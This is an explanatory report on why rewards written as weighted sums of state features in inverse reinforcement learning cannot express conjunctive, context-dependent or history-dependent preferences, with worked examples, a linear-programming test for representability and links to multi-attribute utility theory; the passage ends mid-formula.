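# Preferences that no weighted sum of state features can express, and what inverse reinforcement learning makes of them

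## What does it mean to write a preference as a weighted sum of features?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward, a number that scores each situation, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the program instead receives recordings of someone's behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, credit the idea to Kalman's work on inverse optimal control in 1964 and, under its present name, to Stuart Russell in 1998. They contrast IRL with behavioural cloning, in which a program copies the demonstrated actions directly, without modelling their purpose.

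Many rewards can explain the same recorded behavior, so engineers narrow the search by fixing the form of the reward. At first, they picked a list of features by hand, each a number computed from the current situation, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of them. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists four works from 2004 to 2009 that did this. A weighted sum can express many preferences but not all of them, and which ones it leaves out depends on the chosen features.

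### A driver on a three-lane road

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) tests IRL methods on a simulated three-lane highway. The other vehicles move at a constant speed, and some are police. The driver can change lanes and travel at up to four times the speed of traffic. A simplified version of this road is enough to introduce all the terms.

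The usual mathematical model of such a situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, the driver's speed and lane and the positions of the other vehicles) and a set of actions (speed up, slow down, change lane). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. A starting distribution gives the chance of each initial state, and a reward function r assigns a number to every state. "Markov" means that the chances for the next state depend only on the present state and action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a state as the smallest set of variables that, given the inputs, determines the system's future regardless of its past.

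The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the total. A policy is a rule that gives the driver's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value is the discounted total reward it collects on average.

Suppose the engineer chooses three features for the road:

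- speed, as a fraction of the driver's top speed;
- right lane, which is 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise;
- police nearby, which is 1 when a police vehicle is within two car-lengths and 0 otherwise.

Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s, and w for a list of weights of the same length. A linear reward is one of the form

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

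With weights of 10 for speed, 1 for the right lane and −4 for a nearby police car, driving at top speed in the right lane with no police nearby scores 10 + 1 = 11. Driving at half speed in the middle lane beside a police car scores 5 − 4 = 1. The formula assumes only that each weight stays the same whatever the values of the other features. Going from half speed to top speed therefore adds 5 points whether the road is empty or there is a police car alongside.

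"Linear" here means linear in the features. The engineer can define each feature as any function of the raw measurements. For example, "police nearby" jumps from 0 to 1 at a distance of two car-lengths, so it is not linear in distance.

### Why the value of a policy reduces to a few totals

The linear form has a convenient consequence for whole policies. If the driver follows policy π and passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, then

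V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)]

= w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π).

E is the average over all random outcomes. The step to the second line requires only that the weights stay constant over time, so they can be moved outside the sum and the average. The remaining term, μ(π), is the policy's feature expectation, which is the expected discounted total of each feature. The method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) relies on this identity.

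In the driving example, μ(π) has three entries, and with γ = 0.9 none of them can exceed 10. A cautious policy might have totals of 6 for speed, 8 for the right lane and 1 for police nearby, which gives it a value of 60 + 8 − 4 = 64. A hurried policy with totals of 8, 3 and 2 has a value of 80 + 3 − 8 = 75, so it ranks higher under the weights above.

Two policies with the same feature expectation μ(π) have the same value under every linear reward, but μ(π) leaves out much of how they behave. For example, one driver might slow down beside police cars, while another speeds up beside them and drives slowly elsewhere. Both can accumulate the same total speed and the same total time near police, and no entry in μ(π) counts how often they drove fast near police.

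### From demonstrations to weights

An IRL program receives demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, and usually a model of how the environment responds to actions. It averages the discounted feature totals over the recordings to estimate the demonstrator's feature expectation. It must then find weights, or at least a policy, consistent with that estimate.

The demonstrations alone do not determine the weights. If every weight is zero, all behaviour is optimal, including the recorded behaviour. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) treat this ambiguity as one of the central difficulties of the subject, and the classic methods differ mainly in how they handle it.

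Abbeel and Ng's feature matching looks for a policy whose feature expectation is close to the demonstrator's, which guarantees nearly the same value under any linear reward with weights of bounded size. The maximum-margin approach of Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (*Maximum Margin Planning*, 2006) picks weights under which the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than the alternatives, by a wider margin the more an alternative differs from it. The maximum-entropy approach of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2008) picks the highest-entropy distribution over paths that reproduces the demonstrated feature totals, so a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

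### Why early researchers chose weighted sums

One advantage of a weighted sum is that it has few numbers to learn. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a decision process with more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment. They described a route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. A table with a separate reward for each segment would have needed over 300,000 entries.

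Abbeel and Ng proved a general bound of the same kind. With k features, a tolerated loss of ε and a tolerated chance of failure of δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The requirement grows only a little faster than the number of features, and the number of states does not appear in it at all. The guarantee presupposes, of course, that the true reward is linear in those k features.

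The weights are also easy to read. In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. For the "nice" style, their algorithm learned a weight of −0.077 on collisions, +0.032 on the right lane, and about +0.008 on each of the other two lanes. For the "nasty" style, in which the driver hit as many cars as possible, the collision weight was +0.234. Ziebart and colleagues could express their taxi drivers' preferences in seconds of driving time, including a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment entered. But Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory guarantees the performance of the learned policy, not the particular weights, since other weights could have produced the same behaviour.

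The advantage of a weighted sum that matters most for this report is that it can be reused in new situations. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. If it only copies the expert's turns, it has no basis for choosing a turn at an intersection the expert never visited, but if it learns that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, it can apply that preference to any street whose limits and signs are recorded. Arora and Doshi similarly point out that a slight change in the effects of actions can make a learned policy useless without changing the reward. Ziebart and colleagues relied on this in the taxi study, where they fitted one set of weights across all destinations, even though each destination defines a slightly different decision process.

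The learned weights also predicted routes fairly well. On trips held back from training, the most likely route under those weights shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the taxi driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. Because a weighted sum can model some real preferences this well, its failures are worth studying.

### Inexpressible, given which features?

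Any reward on states is linear if every state has its own indicator feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all others, and each weight is the reward of the matching state. The weighted sum then equals the reward in every state. Abbeel and Ng make this point at the end of their paper, using features that single out each pair of state and action. Similarly, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) used a table of rewards for small sets of states and a linear approximation for large or infinite ones.

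Giving each state its own indicator feature loses the advantages of using features. There are as many weights as states, so the demonstrations have to determine a reward for each state separately, including those the demonstrator never entered. The learned weights also don't transfer to new states. A stretch of road with the police cars in other places consists of new states, which have no indicators or weights. Levine and colleagues likewise say that a reward fitted directly to demonstrations, without features, is unlikely to have meaningful structure and would not be portable to new states.

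Many feature sets lie between three features and one feature per state. In the police task of Levine and colleagues, the driver wants to go as fast as possible but avoids exceeding twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. No weights on speed, right lane and police nearby produce that preference. A weighted sum can express the same preference if we add a fourth feature, equal to 1 when the car exceeds that speed within that distance of a police vehicle. For example, the weights could be 10 on speed and −20 on the new feature. Going from half speed to top speed then raises the reward from 5 to 10 on an open road, but lowers it from 5 to −10 beside a police car.

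So anyone who claims that a preference is inexpressible has to specify the features. For a given list, a short calculation can show whether suitable weights exist. In practice, a person writes the list and has to guess in advance which combinations of features will matter. Choi and Kim (2013) observe in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is often difficult to specify by hand features in which the true reward is linear. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2010) used an algorithm to build the combinations from simpler component features. The learned reward then applies in any new environment where those components are well defined.

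Leaving out a relevant feature is a different problem. If the engineer omits police, the weighted sum can't represent the driver's attitude to them, but adding one more feature of the same simple kind may fix this. The harder cases are those in which a weighted sum fails even though every relevant quantity is already on the list.

### Three kinds of preference that fall outside

Under a conjunctive preference, something has value only when several features hold together. For example, someone in a power cut wants a torch and batteries. Neither gives light without the other, so adding a fixed value for each gets the value of the pair wrong. The 2011 paper by Levine and colleagues contains an artificial example called objectworld, a grid scattered with coloured objects. The reward is positive in cells that are both within three cells of one colour and within two cells of another, negative in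 cells near only the first colour, and zero everywhere else.

In a context reversal, a feature that is good in one setting is bad in another. For example, someone may want a window open on a hot afternoon but closed on a freezing night. If the features are "window open" and "freezing", then "window open" needs a positive weight in the afternoon and a negative one at night, but a linear reward gives each feature a single fixed weight. The same problem arises for the driver who likes speed except beside police cars.

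A history-dependent preference concerns the order of events, or whether something happened earlier. Suppose someone driving home wants to post a letter on the way. If the state consists of the car's position, lane and speed, then arriving home is the same state whether or not the letter was posted, and any reward on states has to score both arrivals equally. Gammelli and colleagues advise leaving out of the state whatever is irrelevant to the problem, and the letter is irrelevant to predicting how a car moves. Adding an indicator feature for each state, which is enough for the torch and window examples, doesn't help here because both arrivals are the same state. The state itself has to record whether the letter has been posted.

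## When do features interact in a way that no weights can capture?

Take the person in the power cut who needs both a torch and batteries. Let a be 1 if they have a torch and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if they have batteries and 0 otherwise. These features give four states, so a reward amounts to four numbers: r(0,0), r(1,0), r(0,1) and r(1,1), with the torch written first. One formula fits any four numbers:

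r(a,b) = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b + w₁₂ab

Substituting the states one at a time gives the coefficients. With neither item, every term except w₀ vanishes, so w₀ = r(0,0). The torch alone gives w₁ = r(1,0) − r(0,0), and the batteries alone give w₂ = r(0,1) − r(0,0). The last coefficient makes up whatever is still missing from r(1,1):

w₁₂ = r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0)

The formula is the interaction expansion of the reward, and w₁₂ is called its double difference because its terms can be grouped as [r(1,1) − r(0,1)] − [r(1,0) − r(0,0)]. This is the amount a torch adds for someone who has batteries, minus the amount it adds for someone who has none. A weighted sum of a and b has no ab term, so its double difference is always zero. If having both items is worth 1 and every other state is worth 0, the double difference is 1, so no weights on a and b can reproduce that reward.

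A weighted sum can include the constant w₀ if an engineer adds a feature that always equals 1. In a process that never ends, the constant adds the same amount, w₀/(1−γ), to the value of every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

An interaction is visible only if all four states occur. A car can't be in the left lane and the right lane at once, so an indicator for each lane allows only three states, and w₀, w₁ and w₂ can match any three numbers. The same thing happens by accident if nobody in the recordings had both items. Weights will then fit every state in the data, and the misfit will appear only in an environment where the missing combination occurs.

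### Complements, substitutes and vetoes

The table lists six preferences over two yes-or-no features. The health and wealth values come from *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013). The speed values come from the highway example, where the reward was 10 times speed, minus 20 for going fast beside a police car.

| Features a and b | Neither | a only | b only | Both | Double difference |
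|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torch, batteries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two spare keys to the same door | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Picnic, rain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sugar in the tea, honey in the tea | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Top speed instead of half speed, police nearby | 5 | 10 | 5 | −10 | −20 |
| Health, wealth | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Features are complements when the double difference is positive, meaning that together they add more than the sum of what each adds alone, and they add less than that sum when it is negative. The two keys are substitutes because either one opens the door and the second adds nothing. Rain acts as a veto on the picnic. The tea drinker finds plain tea too bitter and tea with both sweeteners too sweet, so the preference is an exclusive-or, for one sweetener but not both.

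The size of the double difference matters as well as its sign. Feature a adds w₁ when b is absent and w₁ + w₁₂ when b is present. For the keys and the picnic, w₁ + w₁₂ is 1 − 1 = 0, so a has no effect when b is present. For sugar it is 1 − 2 = −1, and for speed it is 5 − 20 = −15, so in both cases a helps when b is absent and does harm when b is present.

The sign of the double difference also depends on how the engineer words the features. Replacing a yes-or-no feature with its opposite reverses the sign but doesn't change whether the double difference is zero. If "rain" becomes "dry weather", the picnic has value only when both features hold, and the double difference changes from −1 to 1. So a veto is a conjunctive preference with one feature negated. Choi and Kim's algorithm can negate a feature before joining it to others.

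With more features, the expansion needs more terms. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, set out the general version, which assigns one coefficient to every group of features. For three features, the coefficient on abc is

w₁₂₃ = r(1,1,1) − r(1,1,0) − r(1,0,1) − r(0,1,1) + r(1,0,0) + r(0,1,0) + r(0,0,1) − r(0,0,0)

A reward over k yes-or-no features has 2ᵏ coefficients in general, but a linear reward uses only the constant and the k coefficients on single features. Checking pairs of features is enough to tell whether a reward is linear. The double difference must be zero for every pair, at every setting of the other features. Each feature then adds the same amount whatever the values of the others, as a weighted sum requires.

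A weighted sum can also fail when a feature has more than two values. A driver might care a lot about getting from a standstill to half speed but little about going faster. A single weight on speed can't express that, even if speed doesn't interact with any other feature. The additive models that Grabisch and Labreuche describe avoid the problem by giving each feature its own curve, so the total is u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₖ(xₖ). An engineer can get the same effect with weights by splitting a feature into indicators. Choi and Kim did this for the highway task, with four features for the speeds, three for the lanes and 24 for distances to other vehicles. Weights on these 31 features can represent any curve for speed, but they still can't make high speed bad only near the police.

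### Values, rankings and behaviour

If the double difference is nonzero, no weights can reproduce the reward's values. Some weights might still rank the states correctly, or lead to the right behaviour in a particular environment.

In the example from Bacchus and Grove, the order survives. Weights of 2 on health and 1 on wealth give scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in the same order as the true utilities of 5, 2, 1 and 0. This works because the true utility is a product in disguise:

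u = (2h + 1)(w + 1) − 1

where h and w here stand for health and wealth. Adding 1 and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and neither step changes the order.

Both steps change averages, however. Bacchus and Grove compare two gambles. The first gives each of the four states a probability of 1/4 and has an expected utility of 2. The second gives probability 1/2 to having both health and wealth and 1/2 to having neither, and has an expected utility of 5/2. Both gambles give a 1/2 chance of health and a 1/2 chance of wealth, so every weighted sum scores the two gambles equally.

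This matters for inverse reinforcement learning because a policy is, in effect, a gamble over states. The discounted share of time it spends in each state is (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), and these shares add up to 1. The policy's value is the average reward under those shares, divided by 1−γ. A policy that splits its time equally between the best and worst states therefore has the same feature expectation as one that splits it equally among all four states, even if the person much prefers the first.

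The torch and batteries are a harder case. The person wants both together and is indifferent between having only the torch, only the batteries and neither. Any two positive weights correctly rank having both highest, but weights can reproduce the indifference only if both are zero, and then having both is worth nothing too.

A weighted sum can also get trade-offs wrong. Suppose the person has time to visit only one of two shops before dark. The first always has torches but never batteries, and the second has both with probability 0.3 and otherwise has neither. The person should go to the second shop, since the first offers no chance of light. But with a weight of 1 on each item, the first shop scores 1 and the second scores 0.6. Adjusting the weights doesn't solve the problem in general. Whichever item has the larger weight accounts for at least half of the total, so a shop that is certain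 to have only that item scores higher than one with a 30% chance of having both.

A small change in the values can remove the ties, but the bad trade-off remains. Suppose the person takes slight comfort in owning a torch, worth 0.02, or batteries, worth 0.01. No states are now tied, and weights of 2 for the torch and 1 for the batteries rank all four correctly. But a person who followed these weights would still choose the wrong shop, because it scores 2 and the other scores 0.9, although their true values are 0.02 and 0.3.

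For the tea drinker, even the strict comparisons are out of reach. As lists of features,

(1,0) + (0,1) = (1,1) + (0,0)

so under any weights, the two good cups have the same total score as the two bad ones. They can't both score higher than both bad cups. Yet behaviour can come out right by luck. With a weight of 1 on sugar and −1 on honey, the highest-scoring cup has sugar and no honey, and the drinker is perfectly happy with it. The mistake appears on the day the sugar runs out. The weights then favour plain tea, while the drinker would have wanted honey.

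Weights can give the right ranking but the wrong behaviour, as in the shops example, and the tea example shows the reverse. The right behaviour is guaranteed in every continuing environment with the same features only if the weighted sum matches the reward's values, up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, draw a similar distinction. They allow any reward on states, actions and next states, and they find a different kind of obstacle, such as an exclusive-or over whole policies. But they also ask what a reward has to get right, which might be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of the paths an agent can take. Their illustration is a small grid with a goal square and a fire square. If the task is only "reach the goal as quickly as possible", it doesn't specify whether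 standing still forever is better or worse than walking into the fire. Demonstrations of good behaviour are incomplete in the same way. For example, a recording of someone making tea with sugar doesn't reveal what they think of honey.

### A test for any list of comparisons

An interaction between two features is easy to check by hand. For longer lists of features, a general test works on any finite set of comparisons of the form "state s is better than state t".

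For each comparison i, subtract the features of the worse state from those of the better one to get a difference vector, dᵢ = φ(sᵢ) − φ(tᵢ). Weights agree with the comparison exactly when w·dᵢ > 0. Either some w satisfies all of these inequalities at once, or there are numbers λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero, for which

λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … + λₘdₘ = 0

and never both. Mathematicians call a result of this form a theorem of the alternative.

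Both can't hold, because multiplying the sum by w makes each term with a positive λᵢ positive, yet the total is zero. To see why one of them must hold, consider the weighted averages of the difference vectors, which form a solid shape with flat sides. If no combination of the vectors makes zero, this shape doesn't contain the origin. Let w be the point of the shape nearest the origin. Every point of the shape lies on or beyond the plane that passes through w at right angles to it, so w·dᵢ is at least |w|², which is positive.

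For the tea, "sugar alone is better than both" gives (0,−1), and "honey alone is better than neither" gives (0,1). The two vectors add up to zero, so no weights can satisfy both comparisons.

Grabisch and Labreuche discuss a less obvious failure, in which examiners mark students in mathematics, physics and languages. A higher mark in any subject is always better. Among students with 40 in mathematics, the examiners prefer one with 90 in physics and 60 in languages to one with those two marks reversed. Among students with 80 in mathematics, they prefer the one with the higher language mark. Subtracting the other student's marks from the preferred student's gives (0, 30, −30) in the first case and (0, −30, 30) in the second. No weights can make both weighted sums positive, because the two vectors add to zero. Applying a separate nonlinear function to each mark before adding wouldn't help, because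 the mathematics mark is the same on both sides of each comparison and drops out.

A tie between two states becomes the equation w·d = 0, and its λ can be positive or negative. A contradiction must then include at least one strict comparison. In the torch example, "both is better than neither" gives (1,1). The ties "a torch is no better than nothing" and "batteries are no better than nothing" give (1,0) and (0,1). Subtracting these from (1,1) leaves zero, so no weights fit all three preferences.

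A computer can run the test with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The program looks for the weights w and the largest number t such that

w·dᵢ ≥ t for every strict comparison, and −1 ≤ wⱼ ≤ 1 for every feature.

Setting everything to zero always satisfies the constraints, so the best t is never negative. If it is positive, the program has found suitable weights. If it is zero, none exist, and the solver's output also gives the λᵢ, which identify a set of conflicting comparisons.

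Whether weights can capture an interaction depends on which features are used. In the driver example, with speed, right lane and police nearby as the features, preferring top speed to half speed on an open road gives the vector (0.5, 0, 0). The opposite preference beside a police car gives (−0.5, 0, 0). No weights satisfy both preferences, so the best t is zero. Adding a feature for speeding near police changes the vectors to (0.5, 0, 0, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 0, −1). Weights of 1 on speed and −1 on the new feature then satisfy both preferences, with t = 0.5.

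The same method applies to behaviour if feature expectations replace features. The vectors μ(π) − μ(π′), one for each alternative policy π′, then test whether any weights make policy π strictly better than all the alternatives. A similar test covers exact values, where the weights must satisfy w·φ(s) = r(s) in every state. Such weights exist unless some linear combination of the feature vectors is zero while the same combination of the rewards is not. For two yes-or-no features and a constant, the only combination of feature vectors that equals zero, up to scale, is φ(1,1) − φ(1,0) − φ(0,1) + φ(0,0), so weights exist exactly when the same combination of rewards, the double difference, is also zero.

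The version for rankings comes from work on the foundations of probability. *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* (Snow, 2005) reports that Dana Scott stated it in 1964 and credited the essential idea to a 1959 paper by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) gives a modern proof and adds that whenever the test fails in this setting, the λᵢ can be whole numbers. One can therefore write any contradiction as a list of comparisons, possibly with repeats, in which each feature appears equally often on the two sides.

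### A ranking with no reversals and no weights

In the examples so far where weights failed, a preference changed when another feature changed. Sugar was good without honey and bad with it, and the choice between two students depended on their mathematics mark. Weights can fail to exist even when no preference changes in this way.

The probability theorist Bruno de Finetti made essentially this conjecture in 1949. He was ranking events by how likely they seemed. Each event is a set of basic outcomes, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. The mathematics is the same for ranking bags of useful items, with positive weights in place of probabilities. De Finetti's main condition was that adding the same items to two bags never changes which is better. If a torch is better than a blanket, a torch and a flask must be better than a blanket and a flask.

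The conjecture holds for up to four items. At five it fails, as Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed with a complete ranking of all 32 bags that can be made from items a, b, c, d and e. It satisfies de Finetti's condition and includes these four comparisons, which Snow quotes:

- {a, c, d} is better than {b, e};
- {a, e} is better than {c, d};
- {b, c} is better than {a, d};
- {d} is better than {a, c}.

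Taken together, the better bags contain a, c and d twice each and b and e once each, and so do the worse bags. The two sides therefore have equal totals under any weights. But if each better bag outweighed the worse bag it is paired with, the better side would have the larger total, so no weights can express all of these preferences.

Such rankings can be very close to ones that weights do produce. In *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders*, Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko (2011) start with five items that weigh 7, 10, 16, 20 and 22, and rank bags of them by total weight. The bag {1,2}, which weighs 17, comes immediately below {4}, which weighs 20. They swap these two, and de Finetti's condition then requires swapping every pair of bags formed by adding the same items to both. The new ranking still satisfies the condition, but no weights produce it.

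No weights can capture the new order because the swap leaves three close comparisons unchanged. {1,4} beats {2,3} by 27 to 26, {2,4} beats {1,5} by 30 to 29, and {3,5} beats {1,2,4} by 38 to 37. When these are combined with the new comparison, {1,2} over {4}, the winning sets contain items 1, 2 and 4 twice and items 3 and 5 once, and so do the losing sets, so any weights give both the same total.

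Contradictions can also be longer than four comparisons. *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures* (Slinko, 2007) surveys what is known about their length. No finite list of conditions is enough for every number of items. Kraft and colleagues proved that the shortest contradiction among n items involves at most n + 1 different comparisons. Peter Fishburn found rankings that require at least n − 1, and conjectured that none require more. *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability* (Conder and Slinko) disproved this with a ranking of seven items whose shortest contradiction involves seven comparisons. Checking a person's answers two or three at a time could miss all of these contradictions, but the linear program considers every comparison at once.

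If features have more than two levels, two of them are enough. Slinko gives an example of Fishburn's that one can read as a ranking of flats by size and location, from worst to best:

1. small, remote
2. small, suburban
3. medium, remote
4. medium, suburban
5. large, remote
6. small, central
7. medium, central
8. large, suburban
9. large, central

The list always ranks larger above smaller in a given location, and more central above less central at a given size. It also ranks medium-remote above small-suburban, small-central above large-remote, and large-suburban above medium-central. Each size and each location appears once on each side of those three comparisons, so if options were scored by adding points for size and location, the two sides would have equal totals. The preferred side would need a higher total, so no way of adding points for size and location can produce this order.

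The distinction between values and rankings matters in practice. If the reward's values are known, checking the double difference of every pair of features in every setting of the others shows whether weights exist. No check on pairs of features is enough when only a ranking is known.

### Additive independence

Decision theorists studied the same problem as multi-attribute utility theory, where an "attribute" is what this report calls a feature. They wanted to know when an analyst could ask a client about each attribute separately and add up the answers. The standard text is by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa (1976), and Fishburn developed much of the mathematics.

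The strictest condition is additive independence, which Bacchus and Grove define in terms of gambles. Attributes are additively independent if a person is indifferent between any two gambles in which each attribute's values have the same probabilities, however the values of different attributes are combined. This holds exactly when the person's utility is a sum of functions of the individual attributes.

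For yes-or-no features, the probabilities in question are the average feature values, so the condition says that the person cares only about feature expectations. It was already clear that a linear reward has this property. The theorem supplies the converse: if only feature expectations matter, across all possible gambles, then the reward must be linear. With two features, a single question shows why. Offer the person a coin toss between both features and neither, or a coin toss between the first alone and the second alone. The difference in expected reward is

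½[r(1,1) + r(0,0)] − ½[r(1,0) + r(0,1)]

which is half the double difference. Someone who needs a torch and batteries will choose the toss that might deliver both. Someone who wants a spare key will choose the toss that is certain to deliver one. Indifference means that the features don't interact.

A weaker condition, utility independence, requires only that a person's preferences among gambles on some attributes stay the same when the others are fixed at different levels. Health and wealth satisfy it in the earlier example, since rich and poor people both prefer a higher chance of health. So a person asked only whether their preferences about health depend on their wealth will answer "no", even though the double difference is 2. When every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, the utility must be, up to a constant, either a sum of single-attribute functions or a product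 of them, as in the health and wealth example.

In 1967 Fishburn described what to do when additive independence fails only in places. His model adds up functions of small groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap:

U(x) = Σ u_S(x_S), summed over the chosen groups S

On the highway, one function could cover speed and police together and another could cover the lane. The matching condition is that the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities for each group of attributes, rather than for each single attribute. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) credits Bacchus and Grove with the condition's present name, generalized additive independence, and with showing that an analyst can build the groups from simpler judgements about two sets of attributes at a time.

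This model is still a weighted sum, but its features now include combinations of the original ones, and each combination adds to the number of weights to learn. Grabisch and Labreuche prove that groups of at most p attributes are enough if and only if the utility has no interactions among more than p attributes. An ordinary additive model is the case p = 1, and the driver's reward needs p = 2.

The separate functions are harder to interpret than single weights because, as Grabisch and Labreuche point out, the same total can split up in quite different ways. With the spare keys, for instance, the reward is the larger of a and b. One can write it as a single joint function that rises with both features, or as a + b − ab, where the joint term, −ab, falls as they rise. Neither version is more correct, so a negative joint term doesn't by itself mean that the combination is harmful.

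If the data fix the utility in every state, they also determine which groups of features the sum needs. Bacchus and Grove show that if a utility function can be written without one interaction, and can also be written without another, then it can be written without both. One can therefore draw a graph with a dot for each feature and a line between any two that have to appear in the same group. For the driver who cares about speed, lane and police, and dislikes only speeding near police, the graph's only line connects speed and police.

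## What if a feature is good in one context and bad in another?

In a context reversal, such as wanting a window open on a hot afternoon but closed on a freezing night, a person ranks two values of a feature one way in one context and the opposite way in another, while everything else stays the same. In symbols, there are feature values x and x′ and contexts c and c′ with

r(x,c) > r(x′,c) and r(x,c′) < r(x′,c′).

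For the highway driver, x is top speed, x′ is half speed, and the contexts are an open road and a police car nearby.

No linear reward can do this. Suppose speed has weight w₁, and the engineer describes the context with any number of further features c₁, …, cₘ, whose weights are v₁, …, vₘ. Within one context, the difference between two speeds is

r(x,c) − r(x′,c) = (w₁x + Σⱼ vⱼcⱼ) − (w₁x′ + Σⱼ vⱼcⱼ) = w₁(x − x′).

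When two speeds are compared in the same context, the context terms cancel. If w₁ is positive, the higher speed scores better in every context, and if w₁ is negative, the lower speed does. Adding more context features, such as the number of police cars or the time of night, only adds more terms that cancel. A separate curve for the context also cancels, so for the preferred speed to change with the context, a single term has to depend on both.

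Decision theorists call the property behind this proof preferential independence. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) defines a set of attributes as having this property if the person ranks their possible values the same way whatever fixed values the other attributes take. Under a linear reward, every set of features has this property. A ranking can also have the property when no weights produce it, as the five-item ranking of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg does.

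Boutilier and colleagues give two examples of preferences that depend on context. In the first, a diner prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. A weighted sum can express this with one extra feature, equal to 1 for white wine with fish soup and 0 otherwise. In the second, someone choosing evening dress prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match in colour, because a white one would look dull, and a white shirt if they differ, because a red one would look flashy.

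Features for pairs of garments can't express the shirt preference. Let j and p be 1 for a black jacket and black trousers and 0 for white ones, and let D(j,p) be the advantage of the red shirt over the white one. With a feature for every pair, D has the form a + bj + cp, so

D(0,0) + D(1,1) = D(1,0) + D(0,1).

The left side must be positive because the colours match, and the right side must be negative. The engineer needs a feature that involves all three garments, such as "red shirt with a matching jacket and trousers".

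### A change in size or a change in sign

In the interaction expansion, a feature's weight is w₁ when a yes-or-no context is absent and w₁ + w₁₂ when that context is present. A context reversal occurs when these two numbers have opposite signs. If they have the same sign, the context changes only how much the feature matters.

Whether context changes the sign of a feature's effect or only its size, the change is an interaction between state features, as long as the state records the context. A reward that is linear in the separate features cannot express either kind. A change in size alone can reverse a choice if the options differ in more than one feature. Suppose a robot arm can carry a pan straight over the stove, a path of 1 metre, or take a 1.5-metre detour that stays half a metre away. Each metre of travel subtracts 1 point. Each metre of clearance adds 2 points when the stove is hot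 and nothing when it is off. With the stove off, the direct path scores −1 and the detour −1.5. With the stove hot, the direct path scores −1 and the detour −1.5 + 1 = −0.5. The better path changes even though extra clearance never lowers the score and extra distance always does.

An observer who saw only those two choices couldn't tell whether a weight had changed size or sign. They would need to compare options that differ only in clearance.

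Whether a feature switches from good to bad can also depend on the range of the other features. In the health and wealth example, the weight on health is 2(w + 1), where w stands for wealth, so it stays positive, rising from 2 for a poor person to 4 for a rich one. But if the formula were extended to debts, with w below −1, the weight would be negative and illness would score higher than health. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* proves a general version for additive, multiplicative and "quasi-additive" utilities. If such a utility has no upper or lower limit, either it is additive or some preferences reverse.

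### When the other options are the context

A preference between two options sometimes depends on which other options are available. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three such effects from research on consumer choice. A clearly inferior option can make the option that beats it more attractive (the decoy effect), extreme options can make a middle one more attractive (the compromise effect), and similar options can draw choices away from each other (the similarity effect).

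A decoy can even reverse which of two options a person chooses more often. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes a person who chooses y more often than x when only those two are available. Adding z, which is worse than x on both attributes but better than y on one, makes x the more frequent choice. In the paper's model, this happens even though the person's ranking of the options on each attribute stays fixed.

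Going home with x is the same outcome whether or not z was on the shelf, so a reward on outcomes gives r(x) − r(y) the same sign in both cases. Such a reward can't represent a preference between x and y that reverses when z is available, even if it includes interactions between outcome features or a separate indicator for every outcome.

Zhang and colleagues instead write the utility of option j as a function of the whole set S on offer:

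u_j(S) = v_j(∅) + Σₖ v_j({k}) + Σₖ,ₗ v_j({k,l}) + …

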